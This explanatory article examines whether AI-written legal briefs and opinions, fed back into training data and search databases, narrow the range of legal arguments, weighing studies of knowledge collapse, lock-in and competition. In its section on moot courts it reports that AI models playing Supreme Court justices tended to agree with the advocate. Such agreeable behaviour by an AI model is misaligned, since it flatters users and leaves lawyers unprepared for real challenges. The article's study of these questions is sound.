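# Homogenization of expert reasoning when AI-written work becomes the training and reference base

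## How briefs, opinions and AI models feed one another

Homogenization of expert reasoning is a fall in the variety of arguments that members of a profession make. It appears across many people's work, and it can happen even if each piece stays as good as before or improves. In law, lawyers, litigants without lawyers and some judges now draft with large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what they file and publish becomes public record. Developers train later models on parts of that record, and later lawyers search it. The concern is that if the models produce some arguments more often than others, this loop could strengthen that tendency each time round. Some observers expect it to narrow the range of legal arguments and stop the law from developing. Others expect variety to survive or even grow, and a third group replies that the legal profession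 sought and achieved convergence long before AI.

### From one brief to the next

A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a judge that the law favours the client. An opinion is the court's written explanation of its decision. Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, a dataset of US Supreme Court briefs, stress that the two genres work differently. A brief advocates one reading of the law, using headings that nest smaller arguments under larger ones, while an opinion weighs several considerations and presents the outcome as the natural conclusion.

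A precedent is an earlier decision that bears on a later case. In common-law countries such as the United States, precedent is a form of binding law. A lower court has to follow the decisions of the courts above it and may borrow from courts elsewhere. Doctrine is the body of rules and reasons that courts build up case by case.

Suppose a landlord disables a tenant's phone-operated door lock because the rent is late, and the tenant sues. Her lawyer could argue that the landlord evicted her without a court order, that he broke his duty to let her live there undisturbed (the "covenant of quiet enjoyment"), that he used an unfair method of debt collection, or that he ignored the notice clause in the lease. If state law forbids landlords to cut off essential services such as heat and water, the lawyer could also make the odder argument that a working lock on the front door is an essential service.

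Suppose she makes that last argument and the trial judge accepts it. The opinion repeats the reasoning and goes into a database, and a lawyer in the next county cites it in a new brief. If an appeals court then agrees, the argument becomes doctrine that the trial courts below it have to follow. But if the first judge had ruled for the tenant on quiet enjoyment alone and never mentioned essential services, the argument would appear only in the brief. A collection of opinions is already a filtered record of what lawyers argued, which limits what models can learn from it.

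### How a language model learns, and how it looks things up

A model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a slightly higher probability. Legal text nearly always follows "the covenant of quiet" with "enjoyment", and with enough examples the model's predictions do too. The model can memorise passages, but it mostly learns statistical regularities, including how often lawyers answer a given question in a given way.

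Developers then specialise the model. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) explain that models are usually trained first on general text, some of it legal, and then on material closer to the task. Preference tuning is one of these later stages. Raters compare several answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind raters prefer. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, making the preferred answers more likely reduces the combined probability of the others. If raters prefer an answer that leads with quiet enjoyment, the tuned model will offer the essential-service argument less often, even though it learned both in pretraining.

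Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. The software turns the user's question into a search and gives the model the text of the best-matching documents along with the question. The model drafts from both, so the draft depends heavily on how the search ranks documents. In 2025, Woo and colleagues hid case citations in Supreme Court briefs and tested whether search methods could find the missing case. The best method put the right case among its top five results only 31.5% of the time.

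### The training route and the reference route

AI-written work can therefore affect later work in two ways. It can become part of the next model's training corpus (the training route). It can also enter the reference base, meaning the opinions, briefs, articles and databases that people and AI tools search when they write (the reference route). The reference route requires no retraining.

The lock argument could reach a new model through its training data. An AI system drafts the brief, the lawyer files it, and a copy reaches a public archive. Months later a developer downloads the archive, removes duplicates and damaged files, and trains a new model on the rest. One brief among millions hardly changes the model's probabilities. Several hundred briefs making the same argument in different words might, and ordinary duplicate removal would probably miss them because it detects repeated text,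 not repeated reasoning. A lawyer who asks the new model about a disabled lock may then get the argument back with no sign of where it came from. Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to the training documents that influenced it is still an open research problem.

On the reference route, a single brief can influence later work. It may turn up in a search soon after filing, and a second lawyer may then borrow its argument and cite the resulting court opinion, perhaps without using AI at all. This influence is quicker than through training, and it usually leaves a trail of citations. Lawyers have always learned from each other this way, but AI changes how much machine-written text is in the files and whether a person or a machine does the searching.

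The same steps apply equally to a commonplace argument. If most models suggest quiet enjoyment and most lawyers accept the suggestion, that argument becomes more common and its alternatives rarer in both the training route and the reference route. The two routes need different remedies, because a developer who keeps AI-written filings out of a corpus closes the training route but leaves the reference route open. Model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare content and then accuracy, occurs only through the training route.

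### Which legal collections model builders can use

The largest open collections in the United States come from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. Its CourtListener site holds over 10 million opinions, and its RECAP archive holds dockets and filings from the federal courts, whose own system, PACER, charges for documents. According to the project's *Legal Data Resources*, more than 30,000 people have installed a browser extension that sends RECAP copies of the documents they buy from PACER. In 2026 the project added Supreme Court briefs and other filings going back to 2000. Anyone can download the opinions in bulk, and the project's *Bulk Legal Data* lists no known copyright restrictions on those files. Developers can also get the RECAP filings in bulk.

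The Caselaw Access Project is Harvard's digitised collection of some 40 million pages of federal and state decisions, all of which Harvard opened to the public in March 2024. The scans stop in 2018, according to *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026), and the Free Law Project is now scanning later volumes. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so all of Harvard's scans predate it. AI-written legal text reaches open corpora through CourtListener's newer opinions and, above all, through RECAP. Older human-written briefs are also becoming easier to get, and the Internet Archive's *U.S. Supreme Court Records and Briefs* (2026) covers cases from 1830 through 2019.

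These collections have gaps. The Free Law Project says it covers more than 99% of precedential published case law, yet *Validate Your Authority* (2026) retrieved the full text of 239 of 329 citing cases. CourtListener did not yet have some of the others, and some citations used LexisNexis's own numbering, which public projects struggle to resolve.

The two big commercial databases, LexisNexis and Westlaw, are closed. Harvard Magazine's *Making the Public Record Public* (2024) contrasts them with the Harvard collection, which developers can download whole. No one owns the text of a judicial opinion, but publishers can own the headnotes and annotations they add, as Koenecke and colleagues explain. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS Intelligence over its use of Westlaw's headnotes to train a rival search tool. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) lists the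 case among the fair-use disputes that courts had decided against the infringing party by April 2025.

The use of court text to train open models is well documented. *The Pile* (2021), an early public corpus, included opinions from CourtListener but left out the other court records. *Pile of Law* (2022) added more than five billion words of docket entries and filings. For the KL3M corpus, Bommarito and colleagues collected 6.9 million opinions and 16.8 million RECAP documents. They estimate that the RECAP documents contain about four times as much text as the opinions, so a corpus of this kind is weighted toward parties' filings rather than judges' published opinions. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a corpus that includes both CourtListener and the Harvard cases. They avoided datasets of AI-generated text for licensing reasons, but such a rule would not exclude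 a brief that a model drafted and a lawyer signed. Smaller specialised models use the same sources. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), for example, describes pretraining on 8.3 million opinions.

In the clearest documented case of AI-written legal text entering a training corpus, the text didn't pass through the courts. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model, NVIDIA used another company's model, Qwen3, to write 5.4 million summaries of decisions from the Harvard collection, and included them in the pretraining data. When NVIDIA tested its legal datasets as a group on a smaller model, average accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. That gain is a good reason to continue the practice, but accuracy on set tasks doesn't measure whether the model now offers fewer arguments on an open question, which is the issue in dispute.

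Much less is public about the closed models that most lawyers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish itemised lists of their training text. It probably includes court opinions, which are free and well edited, but this is an inference, and a weaker one for RECAP filings. Koenecke and colleagues considered it uncertain how far such companies store and train on the documents that users upload. The vendors of most legal research products discussed in LLRX's *All Things AI Law Librarian-ish, Generative AI, and Legal Research/Education/Technology* (2023) also did not disclose exactly where their case law came from.

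The reference route is easier to observe. In May 2026 the Free Law Project released a connector that lets Claude and other AI assistants search CourtListener directly, including its case law and PACER data. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* lists ChatGPT as a compatible tool. A model can therefore use a filing from RECAP in an answer even if the filing was never in its training corpus.

### Four kinds of diversity, and a way to count arguments

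People who worry about sameness in legal writing can mean at least four things, and the lock dispute separates them.

Diversity of wording is separate from diversity of argument, since forty briefs can phrase the same quiet-enjoyment argument in forty ways. Legal language is also repetitive to begin with. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found lower linguistic diversity in the government documents in *Common Corpus*, another open training corpus, because these documents use fixed terminology.

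Argumentative diversity is the number and spread of substantively different arguments on the same question. If five lawyers each argue for a tenant on a different legal ground, argumentative diversity is high, even if they all copy the same stock phrases.

Diversity of authorities is variety in the cases and statutes that lawyers cite. It can shrink while the arguments stay varied, if lawyers rely on the same few leading cases in every brief. Some concentration is normal. In the Supreme Court briefs that Woo and colleagues collected, most of the cited cases appear only a few times and a few appear very often.

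Diversity of outcomes is variety in what courts decide. Ten courts could all rule for the tenant on five different grounds, or split evenly on whether to accept a single argument. People often want the law to produce uniform outcomes, so a fall in this diversity is not by itself evidence that reasoning has narrowed.

A simple count of arguments misses how unevenly lawyers use them. A better measure is the effective number of arguments:

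N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each argument's share of all the arguments made on the question, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over every argument. The sum with its minus sign is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into N, the number of equally common arguments that would be as unpredictable as the actual mix.

With five equally common arguments, each p is 0.2. The entropy is ln 5, about 1.609, and N is 5.0.

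If quiet enjoyment instead takes 80% and the other four arguments take 5% each, the large share contributes 0.8 × 0.223, or 0.179, to the entropy. Each small share contributes 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.150, and the four together contribute 0.599. The entropy is 0.778, so the effective number N is about 2.2, less than half what it was, even though all five arguments are still in use.

The same example shows how a model could narrow the range of arguments lawyers use without distorting anything it learned. If the model reproduces the 80/5/5/5/5 split perfectly and lawyers draw answers from it at random, N stays at 2.2. But if each lawyer asks for the single best argument and the model returns its most probable one, they all get quiet enjoyment, and N falls to 1.0.

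Bommarito and colleagues also computed entropy for their corpus, but over tokens. The median court opinion scored 7.63 bits, equivalent to about 200 equally common tokens. This measures variety in wording, not how many arguments the opinions contain. To apply the formula to arguments, a coder first has to decide which passages make the same argument, and a coder who draws finer distinctions will get a higher number. Small samples tend to miss rare arguments, which lowers N. The formula also doesn't account for how different the arguments are, so two minor variants of quiet enjoyment count as much as two theories with nothing in common.

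## The view that the loop will narrow argument and freeze the law

Lawyers who appeal a case often need the law to change. If the trial judge rules that a working front-door lock is not an essential service, the tenant's lawyer has to persuade a higher court to read the statute in a way that perhaps no court has before. Cyphert, Perl and Tu (2024) use appellate lawyers as their main example in *AI Cannibalism and the Law*. They reason that a language model predicts new text from existing text, so a lawyer who relies on one to draft an appeal may offer fewer novel arguments, and the law could stagnate.

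"AI cannibalism" is a term from technology journalism for training AI on AI-generated content. Cyphert and colleagues think it makes the problem worse, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Even if developers kept every AI-written brief out of their training data, a lawyer who relied too heavily on a model would still be relying on a record of past law.

### The argument in steps

With the implicit steps filled in, the argument has seven premises:

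1. Lawyers will use models more and more, and many will rely on them for arguments as well as for prose. This is an empirical claim about lawyers.
2. A model that has learned from existing law mostly offers arguments that lawyers have already made. This is an empirical claim about models.
3. Lawyers who rely on a model file what it gives them and search less for anything new. This is empirical too, and it concerns habits, which could change.
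4. AI-drafted filings end up in later training data, and developers cannot reliably filter them out. This is empirical.
5. Models that train on too much of this text offer a narrower range of arguments than earlier models did. This is empirical, and the experiments that bear on it come from outside law.
6. Courts change doctrine mainly in response to arguments that parties put to them, so fewer novel arguments mean slower change. This is an empirical claim about courts.
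7. Law that stops changing in this way becomes more formalist. This is a conceptual claim.

Cyphert and colleagues offer no data on the content of briefs, and they hedge most of these steps with "may" or "could". Some lawyers now rely heavily on AI. In a LexisNexis UK survey reported in LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026), 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on it. LexisNexis sells legal AI tools, though, and a lawyer who depends on AI to summarise contracts may still think up every argument alone.

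Even if models mostly return existing arguments, different lawyers may get different ones. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites research in which models often gave markedly different answers to legal questions after slight changes in wording. Two lawyers who describe the disabled lock differently might therefore get different arguments, though both arguments could be old. Cyphert and colleagues write that even if models can produce new legal ideas, as the next group of observers believes, over-reliance on them could weaken lawyers' own creativity.

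On filtering, they point out that people already struggle to tell AI text from human text, and that developers want ever larger datasets. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a simulation study of models that retrieve their own earlier answers, describes a harder case, in which a writer asks a model for the substance of an article and then writes every word personally. A detector would correctly classify the wording as human, but the ideas would still be the model's. The same would be true of a brief that a lawyer drafts unaided from a model's list of possible arguments. The study notes that people who all read Google's top results produce a similar effect without AI, but at a higher cost per article.

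The step from stagnation to formalism is the weakest. Cyphert and colleagues define legal formalism as the view that a case has a correct outcome, as a maths problem does. Legal realists hold that outcomes do and should depend on public policy and current political values. These are views about how judges decide cases, whereas stagnation concerns how often the rules change. A judge could keep an old rule for openly political reasons, and a formalist judge could overturn a line of cases by strict deduction from a statute. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that if briefs stop including policy arguments for changing a rule, a judge with realist leanings has fewer arguments to draw on.

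### Which claims would disappear first

Catanzaro's *The Dead Law Theory* starts with judges who ask ChatGPT what a statute means. Many critics treat this as a problem of reliability. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), for example, argues that models are not currently fit for legal interpretation because they can produce persuasive, law-like prose without the reasoning that makes an opinion legitimate. Catanzaro thinks better models wouldn't help, because a model manipulates symbols without access to their meaning, which makes using one to interpret law a category error.

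Catanzaro puts much of the blame on originalism, the theory that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when lawmakers adopted it. Catanzaro argues that judges who treat interpretation as measuring past usage have no good reason to reject a machine that does the same. These judges moved from dictionaries to searchable collections of historical text, and generative models are the next step.

Catanzaro expects marginal claims to be lost first as AI-generated text fills the material that later models learn from, and adds that life and liberty depend on those claims. Cyphert and colleagues worry that models trained on their own biased output will make unjust laws harder to undo, with marginalised communities bearing most of the harm.

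This prediction is separate from the theory of meaning. A system could copy rare arguments faithfully without understanding them, or understand them and still drop them because raters preferred common ones. Supporting the prediction therefore requires evidence about training, which the philosophical argument cannot provide.

A "marginal" claim may be rare in the record, or it may come from people with little power. Prisoners file thousands of petitions in the US federal courts each year, and their standard claims are common in the record even though judges usually reject them. Training that loses rare text would probably preserve those claims, but it would threaten the unusual ground that only one petition in a thousand raises.

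### What lawyers lose when they stop writing

The claim that lawyers search less once a model has given them a draft is partly about writing. In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026) begin with the promise made to every first-year law student that the next three years will teach them to "think like a lawyer". They ask what that phrase will mean as models spread through law schools, law firms and companies' legal departments.

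*Mind Your Business*, a column in the ABA Journal, argues that lawyers discover arguments while struggling to put a position into words. It draws on research by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who found that writers generate, test and revise ideas as they write, and on Nancy Sommers's finding that experienced writers use revision to rethink their goals while students treat it as surface repair. If this is right, the tenant's lawyer might think of the essential-service argument only while failing to make quiet enjoyment fit the facts, and might miss it if a model produces a smooth quiet-enjoyment section in seconds.

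A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota offers limited support for this. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 second- and third-year law students wrote a first memo synthesising a packet of legal materials, one group with AI and the other without. Both groups then answered questions and applied the law to a set of facts without AI. The students who had used AI for the memo reasoned no worse at this stage, which counts against a quick loss of skill.

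In the last task, everyone used AI to revise the second memo. Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. AI may have brought the memos closer together in quality, but some of the change could be chance, since a student who happened to do badly the first time would tend to do better on a second try anyway. No group revised without AI, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The result also concerns only quality, and two memos of equal quality can make different arguments. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much legal work and that the effects of sustained reliance are still an open question.

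Legal answers can improve in quality while becoming less varied. The blog post *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* discusses a study in which law professors rated AI answers above those of their colleagues. Its author suggests that a model that reflects the profession's typical views may be excellent for explaining the law but dangerous for "intellectual edge", because law also depends on disagreement.

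### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate how large such an effect might be, though for knowledge in general and not for law. Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of the ideas that people in a society use or can easily find.

The simulation represents everything there is to know on a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with mainstream ideas in the middle and rare or eccentric ones in the tails. Peterson uses a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has somewhat fatter tails than the normal curve.

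Each learner then chooses the way of acquiring knowledge that brings the greatest personal return. Traditional methods cost full price and draw from the whole curve. The AI-assisted method is cheaper, but Peterson assumes it draws from a narrower curve around the mainstream.

The learners' samples also feed into public knowledge, which the simulation represents by smoothing the 100 most recent samples into a new curve. An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw has about a 37% chance of being missing from any particular hundred, even if every learner uses traditional methods. When many learners use the truncated source, ideas in the tails appear even less often. The effect compounds, as The Decoder explains in its report on the paper, because each generation bases its sense of what there is to know on what the previous one preserved.

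To see how far public knowledge has drifted, Peterson measures the Hellinger distance between the public curve and the true one:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

Here p and q are the heights of the two curves at each point x. H is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After nine generations, H was 0.09 with no AI discount, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The main result is that a 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. Peterson gives 3.2 times for the 50% discount, although the rounded distances imply more than four.

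If two normal curves have the same centre, a distance of 0.09 means the narrower curve is about 83% as wide as the other. A distance of 0.22 means it is about 64% as wide, and 0.40 about 41%.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions that AI output is truncated, that learners ignore the benefit their discoveries bring to others, and that the public remembers only 100 samples. It also depends on the chosen size of the discount. The exact shape of the distribution matters less. When Peterson tried fatter tails, collapse got worse mainly at discounts above 30%, and thinner tails changed little.

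Independent research supports the truncation but suggests a different cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews studies showing that models produce less varied output than their training data would allow. The cause those studies identify most consistently is post-training, the later stages that include preference tuning, whereas Cyphert and colleagues' appellate argument blames the limits of the training data. If tuning causes most of the narrowing, a developer or a determined user might be able to recover some of the arguments that a legal model learned but rarely produces.

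Peterson argues that people, unlike models, can choose where they learn, and can hold off collapse if they see enough value in seeking out diverse sources, as The Decoder reports. A lawyer whose standard argument is about to lose has good reason to spend six hours in the archives. But a lawyer on a flat fee who already has an adequate quiet-enjoyment argument has little reason to do that research, because the benefit of testing the essential-service theory would go mostly to other tenants in later cases.

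### A later model, in which people stop making the effort

A second model of knowledge collapse centres on that gap between private and public benefit. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work something out for themselves gain both, and a little of the general knowledge passes to everyone else. AI that gives good advice on the particular situation gives people less reason to make that effort, so the shared stock stops growing. Useful general knowledge could gradually disappear, according to the Stone Center's summary in *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026).

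The tenant's lawyer fits this description well. In researching one client's lock, the lawyer also produces a brief that others can search. If a model answers the client's question from existing briefs, the client may do just as well, but nobody has added anything for the next lawyer to find. This can happen even when AI output isn't truncated.

The model's weak point is that its result depends on how much people cut their own effort as AI improves, which the modelers did not measure. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal, makes this point while accepting that the risk is real. It also finds the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend.

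Other simulations suggest a way to avoid this outcome. Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution, is that adding people who copy others does not make a population better off on average, even though copying takes less effort than learning first-hand. This is because copying works only while someone else is still learning first-hand. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox held unless people could override the AI and learn afresh after a copied answer failed. For this to work in law, lawyers would have to notice when a copied argument fails, which is hard if they win with a common argument and never make a better one, though easy if they lose.

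### Lock-in

The long-run claim requires that models learn from people who have already learned from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) states this claim in its general form. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays so while the alternatives fade or vanish.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person combines with their own evidence. People mistakenly treat the announcement as independent, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count that evidence twice and report their updated beliefs to the AI, which pools them again.

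Whether this does lasting harm depends on trust. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. One trip round the loop multiplies the weight of recycled opinion by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is above 1, recycled opinion gains weight exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging on the truth. In their simulations, groups found the true value when the product was 0.9, and every group settled on a false one when it was 1.1. With 100 people and one AI, any weights above 0.1 push the product above 1. They note that people may trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, so a large population does not automatically have a product above 1.

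The researchers also ran a text-based simulation. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that formed its view from theirs. In a run about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the Supreme Court, opinions started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language. But the same model simulated everyone, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so some of the convergence came from the setup.

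Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in people's own messages after OpenAI released new GPT versions. In some cases variety rose over time instead, perhaps because people learned to use the models for more things. A new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what for, so the drops suggest a feedback loop but fall well short of proving one. The messages came from general conversations, so they don't directly measure legal argument.

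Applying the hypothesis to law is therefore an inference, and it fits law only in part. In the mathematical model, new measurements keep pulling people toward a true value, but many legal questions have no answer apart from what courts decide. If lawyers and AI models come to treat quiet enjoyment as the only argument about disabled locks, and courts rule accordingly, a later AI model that repeats it will be stating the law correctly. New statutes and new kinds of dispute will still come from outside the loop, but no measurement will show that the essential-service argument should have won.

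American courts mostly decide the points that parties raise, and appeals courts usually decline to hear an argument that nobody made at trial. Present doctrine could therefore persist without any judge having rejected the alternative. A researcher who read only the opinions would have trouble distinguishing such doctrine from doctrine that had survived repeated challenges, because recent opinions might cite the rule without discussion in both cases. The briefs would show whether anyone was still arguing against the rule.

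## The view that legal argument will stay varied or become more so

Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that AI will make judicial opinions easier to produce, more plentiful and often "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative". Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, offers this as a thought experiment about how judges and readers would respond if effective writing tools became widely available. The essay gives several reasons to expect more variety in legal argument, and some good reasons for doubt.

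### Re's predictions

Courts reject many appeals in a single line because explaining a ruling takes a judge's time. A model that drafts explanations in seconds would let courts attach one to almost every ruling, including trial judges' routine orders. Weak writers would improve most, which would make the quality of explanations more even. Lawyers could then search reasons that courts never used to give, although Re warns that an explanation generated after a ruling may have nothing to do with the judge's actual reasons.

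Re uses "more diverse" mainly to describe style. A judge who can write in only one way could ask a model for another voice, and readers who like lively prose would welcome the change. ChatGPT can turn a passage of an opinion into a hymn about quiet enjoyment, as Re points out, but the hymn contains no new argument. Re also notes that Supreme Court justices with earlier aids, such as law clerks and laptops, have tended to write longer opinions that cite more and are more alike.

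Re's prediction about how judges deliberate is more relevant to legal argument. Judges sometimes change a ruling because they can't write a convincing opinion for it, a problem they describe by saying that the opinion "will not write". This will happen less often with a model that can produce a plausible draft for almost any ruling. Judges will also meet less resistance from clerks, whose yearly turnover now brings in new views. A judge could instead ask the model for the best opposing arguments before deciding, including ones that a poorly funded party missed, but Re expects many judges to do what is easier and have it draft the ruling they already planned.

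In Re's most hopeful scenario, every party can file the most persuasive brief possible, and courts appoint an AI system for any party without one. A rule might even require an AI-written dissent to every opinion. That would partly address the worry about lock-in, since the arguments against a legal doctrine would be on record even if no party had challenged it.

In Re's darker scenario, judges and the public enter an arms race in which judges use AI rhetoric to defend their legitimacy and the public grows more cynical to avoid being fooled. Re argues that legal norms have always depended on persuasive argument being scarce, because scarcity makes it expensive to fight a case against clear law. Once anyone can generate a sophisticated argument for any position, easy cases start to look hard. Readers may then ignore the reasoning and judge a ruling by its result or by who supports it. The record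 would contain more arguments than ever, but they would influence people less.

### Why a lawyer might want a different argument

Opposing lawyers are paid to disagree, but this guarantees only two positions per case. In a hundred disputes over locks, every tenant's lawyer could argue quiet enjoyment and every landlord's lawyer could cite the same lease clause in reply. Legal argument will stay varied only if lawyers on the same side of different cases have a reason to argue differently from one another.

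Lawyers have a reason to vary their arguments, because an opponent may not be ready for one they didn't expect. A landlord's lawyer can ask a popular model what the tenant will probably argue and prepare answers. The tenant's lawyer can ask the same question and choose an argument that isn't on the model's list.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, formalises this incentive with the word game Scattergories. Players have to name, say, a fish beginning with S, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If everyone asks the same chatbot and gets "salmon", nobody scores. In a softer version of the game, a player who gives answer k earns

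d_k / C_k^γ

Here d_k is what the answer is worth to someone who alone gives it, C_k is the number of players who give it, and γ sets how heavily the game penalises duplication. If the players share a tool that ranks the answers correctly, then as their number grows, the share of them giving answer k approaches

d_k^(1/γ) / Σ d_j^(1/γ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the lock dispute worked like this, only two arguments were available, and quiet enjoyment was worth four times as much as essential services. A lawyer with no rivals would always choose quiet enjoyment, so the effective number of arguments would be 1.0. With many rivals and γ = 1, the split would be 80/20 and the effective number about 1.6. With γ = 2, the split would be 67/33 and the effective number about 1.9.

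Raghavan proves that stronger competition produces more diversity, though still less than would be best for the players as a group. Simulated games with six small open models mostly fitted the theory. As the number of players rose, they did better by setting their models to answer more randomly. Rewording the prompt made little difference to how a model ranked answers, but different models ranked them very differently. A lawyer who wants an unexpected argument may therefore do better to switch tools than to rephrase the question.

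However, the theory covers only markets that penalise similarity, and under precedent lawyers benefit from repeating arguments that have already won. When one tenant wins on quiet enjoyment, the next tenant's lawyer can cite the decision. Similarity is still a disadvantage within a single case, because the other side can prepare an answer to an argument it expects. But the other side usually gets to reply in writing anyway, so surprise has limited value.

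### Rivals with the same tool

Chess players have directly opposed interests and can all consult the same engine. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess for more than five years. The site lets players run a finished game through an engine that rates each move and shows the best alternative. Using 42 major platform updates as natural experiments, they found that this feedback caused players to converge on common strategies and narrow their repertoires.

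Rivalry evidently didn't prevent convergence in online chess. The comparison with law is loose, though. Most online players meet strangers and have little chance to prepare a surprise, whereas lawyers know their opponent for months. A chess engine can also identify a strong move very reliably, and nothing can do that for an argument about a door lock. Still, players can evidently value surprise and see their game become more uniform anyway. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. All of them said that surprise still matters between human opponents.

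Go has a longer record. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals left the known opening sequences earlier and more often. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that this disruption was modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of games. Opening diversity had peaked in the early 1980s and was declining well before superhuman AI, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites earlier studies of board games that link AI both to more novel moves and to convergence on fewer patterns. Both can happen if players adopt the same new moves.

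### Cheaper research, busy lawyers and cautious judges

The flat-fee lawyer had little reason to research the essential-service theory. AI makes that research more worthwhile, because a model can search for neglected statutes and sketch ten theories in minutes. This is probably the best reason to expect more variety, and it directly counters the claim that lawyers will stop looking.

But AI has cut the time it takes to draft an argument more than the time it takes to check one. The lawyer still has to read the cases and decide whether to risk credibility on an unusual claim. Under cost pressure, many will stop at the first adequate answer. If a lawyer generates ten theories in minutes but files only one, the other nine add no variety to the record.

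The benefit of varied argument also depends on the judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on 15 appeals that had divided human judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Three of those models, along with others, then judged the appeals in 20 different set-ups. Submissions that mixed types of argument, such as a statute's wording and its purpose, did slightly better than expected in 15 of the 20 set-ups, but the effect was statistically significant in only three.

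The type of argument mattered more. Across all the AI judges, making purpose the main argument instead of text cut the odds of winning by about a third, with the types of the first and last arguments held constant. This preference would probably put the essential-service theory at a disadvantage, because the statute names heat and water and the tenant has to argue from the statute's purpose.

These results concern AI judges and the variety within one submission, so they don't show that human judges penalize unusual theories. They could still matter for human judges. Re suggests that judges who receive many AI-written briefs may ask an AI system to pick out the main arguments, and its preferences would then affect what the judge reads.

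### People who could not afford a lawyer

A growing number of pro se litigants, who go to court without a lawyer, use AI to draft complaints. They could bring kinds of dispute that lawyers rarely take on. For example, a tenant locked out for one night may have a good claim that is worth too little to interest a lawyer. Without AI, that claim and any argument peculiar to it might never reach a court.

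The results so far weaken this hope. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compares federal complaints that show signs of AI writing with those that don't. The flagged complaints contain more citations, but courts dismiss them more often and end the cases earlier, and the filers win no more often. This may be because federal courts look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, while models are better at fluent, citation-heavy prose. Easier drafting may also encourage people to file weaker cases.

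The comparison doesn't measure how varied the arguments were, and a new argument might fail more often because it is new. But early dismissal limits a new argument's influence, because no judge has adopted its reasoning in an opinion that others can cite.

Lawyers with small budgets could also use AI to rehearse. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tests models that play individual Supreme Court justices and question an advocate. The simulations seemed realistic enough to be promising, but the models asked a narrower range of questions and tended to agree with the advocate. A lawyer who practises only against such a model may be unprepared for a question that exposes a weakness or suggests another theory.

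### Whether models only recombine what exists

Cyphert and colleagues base their worry about appellate lawyers on the premise that a model trained on old text produces old arguments. AI systems settled open mathematical problems in 2026, so the strong version of that premise, that such a model can produce only old arguments, is false.

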